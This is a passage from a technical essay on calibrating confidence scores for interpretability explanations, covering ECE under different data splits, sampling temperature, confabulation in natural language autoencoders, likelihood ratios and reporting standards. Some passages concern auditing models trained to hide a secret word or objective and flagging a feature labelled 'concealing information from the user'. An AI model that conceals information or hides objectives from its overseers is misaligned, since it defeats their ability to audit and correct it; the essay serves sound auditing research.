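On the random split, a nearly useless confidence gets an almost perfect ECE after recalibration. The Qwen3-8B oracle wrote a number close to 100 for nearly every answer, and the AUROC before recalibration was 0.516. Isotonic regression can do little with such numbers except replace them with the oracle's average success rate, about 0.41. The ECE is then close to zero because two random halves of the data have nearly the same success rate. A reader who sees 0.41 next to every answer knows how often the oracle is right but still can't tell which answers to trust.

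The split by word shows that recalibrated confidence can be wrong when the success rate changes. Judging from the ECEs, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right in about 52% of the samples used for fitting but only 31% of those used for testing. The recalibrated confidence of about 0.52 was therefore 21 points too high, which accounts for almost all of the remaining error. For Qwen3.6-27B, the two sets of words happened to be about equally hard, so the error stayed low. The team drew the ten words only once, and another draw could have given quite different results.

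More informative confidences also lost some of their calibration on new words. These are the ECEs for Qwen3-8B:

| Confidence | Unseen words, unadjusted | Unseen words, temperature scaling | Unseen words, isotonic | Random split, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.127 | 0.021 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| Five fixed replies | 0.525 | 0.295 | 0.149 | 0.016 |
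| Listed candidates | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.012 |

Platt scaling and beta calibration gave nearly the same results as isotonic regression. For agreement, all three made calibration worse on unseen words, because they learned a success rate that was too high for those words. Temperature scaling improved calibration on unseen words. It fits only one number, so it is less able to learn the difficulty of particular words.

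The same problem would affect feature labels. If an explainer labels each feature several times from different excerpts, a random split puts labels for the same feature on both sides. The researcher should keep all labels for a feature, and for any near-copies of it, on one side. This split tests whether the recalibrated confidence works for new features in the same layers. If people will use the recalibrated confidence on new layers or models, the researcher should hold out whole layers or models.

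### Tuning the agreement between samples

Researchers can adjust the agreement among repeated answers by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the oracle chooses each token. Unlike the T in temperature scaling, the sampling temperature changes the answers themselves. When it is low, the oracle gives its most likely answer almost every time, so agreement is high whether the answer is right or wrong. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, the ECE was 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.040 at 1.75.

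Torrielli and colleagues used a few secret words with known answers to choose the temperature at which average agreement was closest to accuracy. If the oracle was right on 40% of those words, for example, they looked for an average agreement of 40%. They repeated this with 200 random choices of words and measured the ECE on the remaining words. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B.

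Tuning the temperature with five words came close to the best possible result. On Gemma-3-27B, it gave an average ECE of 0.124, compared with 0.117 at the best temperature. On Qwen3-8B, it gave 0.075, slightly worse than the 0.057 at the default temperature of 1.0, which was already the best setting for that oracle. Tuning helps more when the default is poor, as it was for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

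Each of the five words comes with 300 samples, so the method had up to 1,500 answers of known correctness to work with. For feature labels, the equivalent might be five layers with hundreds of checked labels each, rather than five checked labels.

Changing the sampling temperature can also change the ranking, which rescaling can't do. On Gemma-3-27B, the AUROC rose from 0.743 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.887 at 1.0. But the temperature that gives the best calibration may not give the best ranking. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 improved the ECE from 0.147 to 0.077, but lowered the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770 and the accuracy from 22.5% to 17.2%. Sampling at 1.0 and then applying Platt scaling would be better, because this reduced the ECE on unseen words to 0.012 and kept the better ranking.

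Rescaling the answer's token probability is an alternative to agreement that needs less computation, since it uses only one answer. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally good once known answers are available, which holds on the random split but not on unseen words. On unseen words, the best ECE for the rescaled probability was 0.127, about twice the 0.061 for agreement with no adjustment.

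### Agreement as a filter

A researcher who only wants to discard doubtful answers doesn't need a calibrated probability and can filter by agreement, as Bauer and colleagues did. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, about 94% of the answers were right. From the oracle's overall accuracy, we estimate that about 35% of the discarded answers were right too, so failing the filter is only moderate evidence that an answer is wrong.

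A lower threshold keeps more answers and lets through more errors. Bauer and colleagues found that this trade-off is smooth, so a user can choose a threshold to suit how serious a mistake would be. To choose one for a particular error rate, the user still needs some known answers, because eight matching samples could mean 94% accuracy on secret words and a quite different accuracy on feature labels.

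To use this filter on feature labels, a researcher could have the explainer write ten labels for a feature, each from a different sample of excerpts, and keep the feature if eight of them make the same claim. The samples should differ because labels written from the same unrepresentative excerpts can easily share a mistake. The researcher also needs a rule for which wordings count as the same claim, and a lenient rule will favour broad labels.

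### Cues in longer descriptions

Natural language autoencoders write several sentences about a single activation, so one description can contain both true and false claims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The verbalizer gets more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, but this reward doesn't directly require the text to be true.

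The descriptions don't include a confidence, so the team looked for other signs that a claim is reliable. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the claims about each text and checked them. The text is known, so these claims are much easier to verify than claims about the model's internal processing.

Broad claims about a text's theme were more often true than specific claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the description correctly gave the subject but also mentioned a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't contain. Most false claims were similarly wrong in detail but related to the text.

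True claims also recurred at nearby positions more often than false ones. The team generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier positions. This method resembles measuring agreement between samples, except that each description comes from a different activation.

Another check is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was so noisy that this is only a weak test of any single claim.

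These cues help rank claims, but they don't give the probability that a claim is true. They may also overlap, since a broad claim about a text's subject is likely to recur throughout the text. They have been validated only on claims about the text itself. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested might be more reliable if it recurs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this directly.

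Preferring broad claims is a poor way to choose feature labels. A broader claim about one text is less likely to be wrong, but broadening a label such as "the word 'stop'" lowers its precision. Recurrence is more promising, as long as the researcher compares how specific the recurring labels are.

### How training changes the error rate

Reliability measured on one version of an autoencoder may not hold for the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the share of false claims rose as the reconstruction improved. They used different models and a different judge, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

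In one example, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reports that the text is about someone's real name, but suggests three different wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Lek and colleagues also tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. In all four, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text. This standard is strict, because a claim counts as unsupported unless the text states or implies it, even if it correctly describes something the model was computing. Yet a judge shown only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore pass a prediction test even when the text doesn't support most of its claims.

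The team reduced the problem by changing the reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and has to remove the noise. The description earns a reward for making this easier. This also rewards descriptions that rule out some possible activations without changing the average of those that remain, which the original reward misses. The table shows the percentage of unsupported or contradicted claims:

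| Model | Original method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, but a majority of its claims were still unsupported.

Another approach is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder for 500 steps, then added 50 steps in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. Vague claims are less likely to be false, so rewarding accuracy can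 make descriptions less likely to be wrong without making them more informative.

All of these changes alter how often a claim with a given cue is true. If 70% of recurring claims are true before the extra training and 85% afterwards, a confidence of 70% becomes 15 points too low. Researchers therefore need to repeat the calibration whenever they retrain the system that writes the descriptions.

### Why a calibration may fail on other text

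A calibration can fail when the text changes, even if the labels and features stay the same. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change without changing the words.

Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that fired on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than grammar or spelling. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't:

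| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labeled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In a manual check of some failed features, most labels accurately described the texts that activated the feature most strongly. An explainer given only those texts would have had no basis for lower confidence.

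The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karne chose features already known to fire on the sentences in English and Russian. That choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. At layer 53, the miss rate for the same sentences was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin script. With labels from a second explainer, the ratio was 1.36. Karne suggests that the features work less well on kinds of text that were rarer in the model's training data.

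The study didn't measure confidence, but its miss rates show how large the error could be. Suppose an explainer gives each of these layer-53 features a 93% chance of firing on a sentence that fits its label. That estimate would be well calibrated on English paraphrases but 27 points too high on Cyrillic Serbian. The correction for a different base rate wouldn't help, because it adjusts for how common matching text is, and here the features fire less often on matching text.

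A researcher can avoid this error by including every relevant language in the calibration data and checking each one separately. They can also narrow the claim, for example by giving a confidence for "political leaders, in English text". Karne proposes showing the explainer texts in several languages that activate the feature, which might lead to better labels, but hasn't tested this.

A feature's effects can change even when its activations don't. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features of GPT-2 that fire for particular names when the model completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". When the sentences had new names, new places and objects, or a different structure, the features' influence on the model's answer fell substantially, even in cases where they kept firing in the same pattern. A confidence calibrated on whether labels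 predict activations could therefore stay accurate on the new sentences but become more misleading for someone who wants to change the model's answers.

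## When may a confidence count as evidence for a label?

A confidence supports a label only if correct labels receive it more often than wrong ones do. If an explainer writes "95%" next to nine out of ten correct labels and nine out of ten wrong ones, the number is no reason to trust a label. James Hawthorne gives the general rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. For labels, this is

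likelihood ratio = share of correct labels with this confidence / share of wrong labels with this confidence.

A ratio above 1 supports the label, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The update is a multiplication:

new odds that the label is correct = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The strength of a confidence as evidence depends only on the ratio of the share of correct labels that receive it to the share of wrong labels that do, not on how large the shares or the confidence are. If an explainer gives a confidence of 0.6 to 2% of correct labels and 0.2% of wrong ones, the ratio is 10, so a confidence of 0.6 is strong evidence that a label is correct, even though the explainer rarely gives it.

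### Ratios in the 400-label example

The invented explainer got 234 labels right and 166 wrong, so the odds that a label is correct are 234/166 = 1.41, a probability of 0.585. It gave a confidence of 0.95 to 52 of the correct labels (22.2%) and 28 of the wrong ones (16.9%), so that confidence is about 1.32 times as common among correct labels as among wrong ones. A confidence of 0.95 therefore raises the odds to 1.86 and the probability to 0.65. To raise the probability to 0.95, it would have to be 13.5 times as common among correct labels.

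| Confidence | Share of correct labels | Share of wrong labels | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 14.1% | 16.3% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 18.8% | 21.7% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 22.2% | 16.9% | 1.32 | 0.65 |

A confidence of 0.80 is weak evidence against the label here, because this explainer gives that score to wrong labels slightly more often than to correct ones.

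Each confidence value needs its own ratio. Pooling the invented labels with a confidence of 0.90 or more would give a ratio of 1.14, which is too low for 0.95 and too high for 0.90. Doctors have the same problem with antibody levels, because a single cutoff between positive and negative hides that disease is more likely at higher levels. *Current Concepts and Future Directions for the Assessment of Autoantibodies* describes using a separate ratio for each range of results.

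Even with 400 labels, the 95% interval around the ratio of 1.32 runs from 0.87 to 1.99. This interval includes 1, so the data can't rule out that a confidence of 0.95 is no evidence that a label is correct. If the true ratio is 1.32, a researcher would need about 1,800 labels for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 1.

A confidence that every label receives has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The Gemma-2-9B oracle came close to this by giving "100" almost every time. Torrielli and colleagues show two answers from another oracle, Qwen3.6-27B, about a model that was hiding the word "blue". It stated 100% confidence in both, although only one was correct. Agreement among 20 samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

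### Different kinds of wrong label

Likelihood ratios are useful in medicine partly because they depend little on how common a disease is. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, gives this as a reason to use them across clinical settings. Using them across settings is riskier for feature labels, because a label can be wrong in several ways.

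Suppose that 100 of the 166 wrong labels are too broad and 66 are unrelated to their features, and that the explainer gave a confidence of 0.95 to 25 of the broad labels and 3 of the unrelated ones. The likelihood ratio for a confidence of 0.95 is then 4.9 when correct labels are compared with unrelated ones, but 0.89 when they are compared with broad ones. In a layer where nearly all the errors are broad labels, a confidence of 0.95 would therefore be slight evidence against a label, even if the explainer behaved as before. Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, accept only objective ratios, so they refuse to calculate one for a hypothesis that combines several possibilities, such as the hypothesis that a label is wrong.

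The ratio also depends on the claim. Heap and colleagues found that random networks often score about as well as trained ones. A high explanation score therefore has a ratio near 1 for the claim that a network has learned a concept, even where it is good evidence that the label is correct.

### Counting the same examples twice

If nobody has compared an explainer's confidence with its success, the ratio is unknown. It could be 13, 1.3 or below 1. Forensic science has had a long dispute about this kind of missing measurement. PCAST (2017), a council that advised the US president on science and technology, reviewed methods in which an examiner judges whether two samples match. It concluded that only testing can establish how reliable such a method is, and that experience and judgment are no substitute. Specialists in hair comparison replied that an unknown error rate didn't make their field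 less scientific, but the council considered the missing rate the central issue. In an earlier FBI study, DNA tests had shown that 11% of the hairs that examiners called indistinguishable came from different people.

An untested confidence has another problem, which is that it often rests on the same examples as the label. A reader who has already judged the label by its excerpts should use

combined ratio = ratio for the excerpts × ratio for the confidence among labels with equally good excerpts.

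If the explainer's confidence depends only on how consistent the excerpts are, the last term is 1. Suppose 60 of 100 correct labels and 20 of 100 wrong labels have consistent excerpts. The ratio for consistent excerpts is 3, so these 80 labels are 75% likely to be correct. If the explainer rates exactly these labels High, a reader who multiplies by 3 again gets odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, but only 60 of the 80 are correct.

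In this case, someone who never sees the excerpts can still use the rating as a summary of them, as long as they count it as evidence only once.

The ratings that Zhuo and colleagues collect reflect how clear the evidence in the prompt is. GPT-5.5 is supposed to answer Medium if only the activating excerpts or only the promoted tokens are clear, so a label that describes the activating text perfectly could get Medium because the promoted tokens look like noise. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and returns a description and an interpretability score. The researchers compared its output with human annotators' judgments, which can show that GPT-4o applies the scoring rules as people do, but not whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text.

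Ratios can generally be multiplied only when the findings are independent. Three independent findings with a ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 125, but three versions of the same finding still give 5. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on detecting adulterated honey, recommends keeping only one of two strongly correlated findings as a cautious approach. If the confidence and the explanation score were tested in separate studies, nobody knows how much the two overlap. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same situation in medicine, where the simplest solution is to assume independence, and calls that assumption strong.

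New tests can provide evidence missing from the excerpts originally used to write a label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that revises labels. For each candidate label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the phrasing was informal French, which was the most important detail.

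Even this system counts some evidence twice. It ranks labels by averaging seven measures, including the p-value of a t-test and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average activations, measured in standard deviations. When the number of prompts is fixed, each of these two measures almost completely determines the other.

### A rubric that adds confidence to the total

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, added a confidence rating into a score for how interpretable a feature is. They compared the neurons of a small language model with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on it. The rater was a person, Adam Jermyn, who was one of the authors and worked blind. He formed an interpretation of each feature from its activating texts and the tokens it promotes, and then gave points:

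| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| Fit with the strongly activating tokens | 0 to 5 |
| Fit with the promoted tokens | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, a clear gap in strength between them and the rest | 0 or 1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15, because the item about a gap does not apply when the fit with the promoted tokens is perfect. To avoid judging features only by their strongest activations, the team divided each feature's activation range into 11 intervals and scored intervals separately. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where a 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

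The difference between features and neurons doesn't depend on the confidence points. An interval with a total of 12 must have earned at least 9 of the 11 points for the other items. Without the confidence rating, at least half of the feature intervals would still score 9 or more, and the median neuron would still score 0. The total is good evidence that this rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

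A total of 12 out of 14 doesn't mean that an interpretation has an 86% chance of being right. The confidence points also draw on the same evidence as the ratings of fit, and they can change whether a feature counts as interpretable. Bricken and colleagues considered features "quite interpretable" above 8 points, a cutoff they called very subjective. A feature with 6 points for the other items and 3 for confidence would pass with 9, while one with 7 and 1 would fall short with 8, even though it scored higher on the other items combined.

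The rubric gives points for a specific interpretation whether or not it is true. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates criteria that give inconclusive evidence that a unit has a single meaning from criteria that only make the unit easier for people to understand. The rubric adds both kinds together.

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude write explanations and use them to predict activations on unseen text. Claude predicted activations much better for features than for neurons, which supports the rubric's main comparison. But this tested Claude's explanations rather than Jermyn's, so nobody knows whether his interpretations with a confidence of 3 were right more often than those with a confidence of 2.

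A person's confidence can be strong evidence. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a study of eyewitnesses, cites a review in which adults who identified a suspect with high confidence were usually 95% to 100% correct. Researchers could learn this only by comparing confidence with accuracy, which they did in laboratory studies under ideal conditions. We can't infer from their result how often confident people are right when they rate features, and a rate measured for humans wouldn't apply to a language model using the same rubric.

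### Poor calibration with a good ranking

A badly calibrated score can still meet these requirements, because the likelihood ratio measures how well the score separates correct labels from wrong ones. If an explainer gives "60%" to 40% of its correct labels and 5% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 8. At a base rate of 0.585, a label with this confidence is 92% likely to be correct. The stated 60% is far too low, but it is excellent evidence once someone has measured how often the explainer gives it to correct and wrong labels.

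Without that measurement, a reader can't tell whether a confidence of "60%" is evidence for or against a label. The measured ratio applies only to similar features, prompts and explainers, just as recalibration learned on some secret words worked less well on others.

### Choosing what to check first

People can reasonably use an untested confidence to decide which labels to check first. Torrielli and colleagues consider the untested case the hardest and most important for auditing, because someone looking for a hidden objective has neither a list of candidates nor examples with known answers. They recommend ranking the oracle's answers by token probability or agreement and checking the most confident ones by hand.

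Mistakes in the order of checking usually do little harm. With the 400 invented labels, checking the 80 at a confidence of 0.95 would find 52 correct labels, compared with about 47 in a random 80. Checking the 80 at 0.70 or below would find 38 wrong labels, compared with about 33 in a random 80. If confidence doesn't predict correctness, the order is no worse than random. It can be worse if the ranking is backwards, as it was for the numbers the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote.

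Using confidence to choose which labels to check doesn't justify accepting the unchecked ones. Labels chosen this way are also a poor sample for estimating overall accuracy. An auditor who can check 100 labels might choose 70 by confidence and 30 at random, then use the random ones to estimate overall accuracy and get some initial evidence of whether confidence predicts correctness.

### Knowledge that the test misses

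An explainer could also be right to be confident in a label that fails the test. Tian and colleagues found eight features with explanation scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new texts written to resemble the features' examples. For three of the eight, they suspect the test was at fault, because the new texts may have started too abruptly with the words meant to activate the feature.

Some explainers also have information that isn't in the excerpts. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction, without any example texts. When they injected several directions at once, the model's explanation combined their meanings. Confidence from such a system might add evidence even for a reader who has studied every excerpt.

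A better test should detect extra knowledge of this kind. A researcher could take labels that failed the automatic test, some with high confidence and some with low, and have people check them against new texts. If 30% of the high-confidence labels turn out to be correct, compared with 5% of the low-confidence ones, the confidence contains information that the automatic test missed. Without such a check, a conflict between the confidence and the test is a reason to examine both more closely, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

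### What a report should state

Readers can work out what a confidence is worth if the report contains the following information, shown here for the 400 invented labels:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| How the explainer gave its confidence | A number from 0 to 1, written after the label and before any test, with the full prompt |
| What counts as success | Detection accuracy of at least 0.7 on 100 new excerpts |
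| Base rates | 58.5% of labels pass; half the excerpts activate the feature, compared with 0.1% of ordinary text |
| Scorer errors | Passes 95% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, based on human checks of 100 labels of each kind |
| Sample | 400 features drawn at random from one layer |
| Curve | Success rates at five confidence values, with 20, 60, 80, 160 and 80 labels |
| Discrimination | AUROC of 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.61 |

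Researchers who describe how the explainer gave its confidence should also state whether it chose from a list that always included the right answer. PCAST found that firearms studies with this design had underestimated the rates of false matches and inconclusive results by more than 100-fold.

Readers can use the success rates and counts to calculate a ratio for each confidence value, then combine it with their own base rate. If only 20% of a reader's labels are correct, a ratio of 1.32 raises the probability that a label is correct to 25%, not 65%.

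Correcting for the scorer's error rates in the table raises the ratio for a confidence of 0.95 from 1.32 to 1.49, but lowers the probability that a label with that confidence is correct from 0.65 to 0.54.

### Flagging a model because of one feature

Suppose an auditor will flag a model before its release if a particular label is at least 80% likely to be correct. The label is "concealing information from the user", its feature is active while the model answers a customer, and the explainer's confidence in the label is 0.95. With the measured ratio of 1.32, this confidence raises the probability that the label is correct from 0.585 to 0.65, so the auditor doesn't flag the model. The auditor would have flagged it if they had treated 0.95 as the probability. The confidence can change the decision only if the auditor's threshold lies between 0.585 and 0.65.

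Even 0.65 is probably too high, because the auditor found this label by searching a large collection for alarming words. Suppose that 100 of a million features track concealment and all have this label, but the explainer also gives it by mistake to one in 2,000 of the others. About 600 features then have the label, and it is correct for only 17% of them. A confidence of 0.95 raises the probability that the label is correct to 21%, if the ratio of 1.32 still holds for such labels.

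It would help much more if the auditor tested the feature directly on new texts, including honest answers about secrets and privacy, which would also activate a broader feature. If correct labels pass this test 90% of the time and wrong ones 9% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that the label is correct from 21% to about 72%, which is still below the auditor's threshold. Even if the feature does track concealment, it could be active because the customer asked for a summary of a spy novel.
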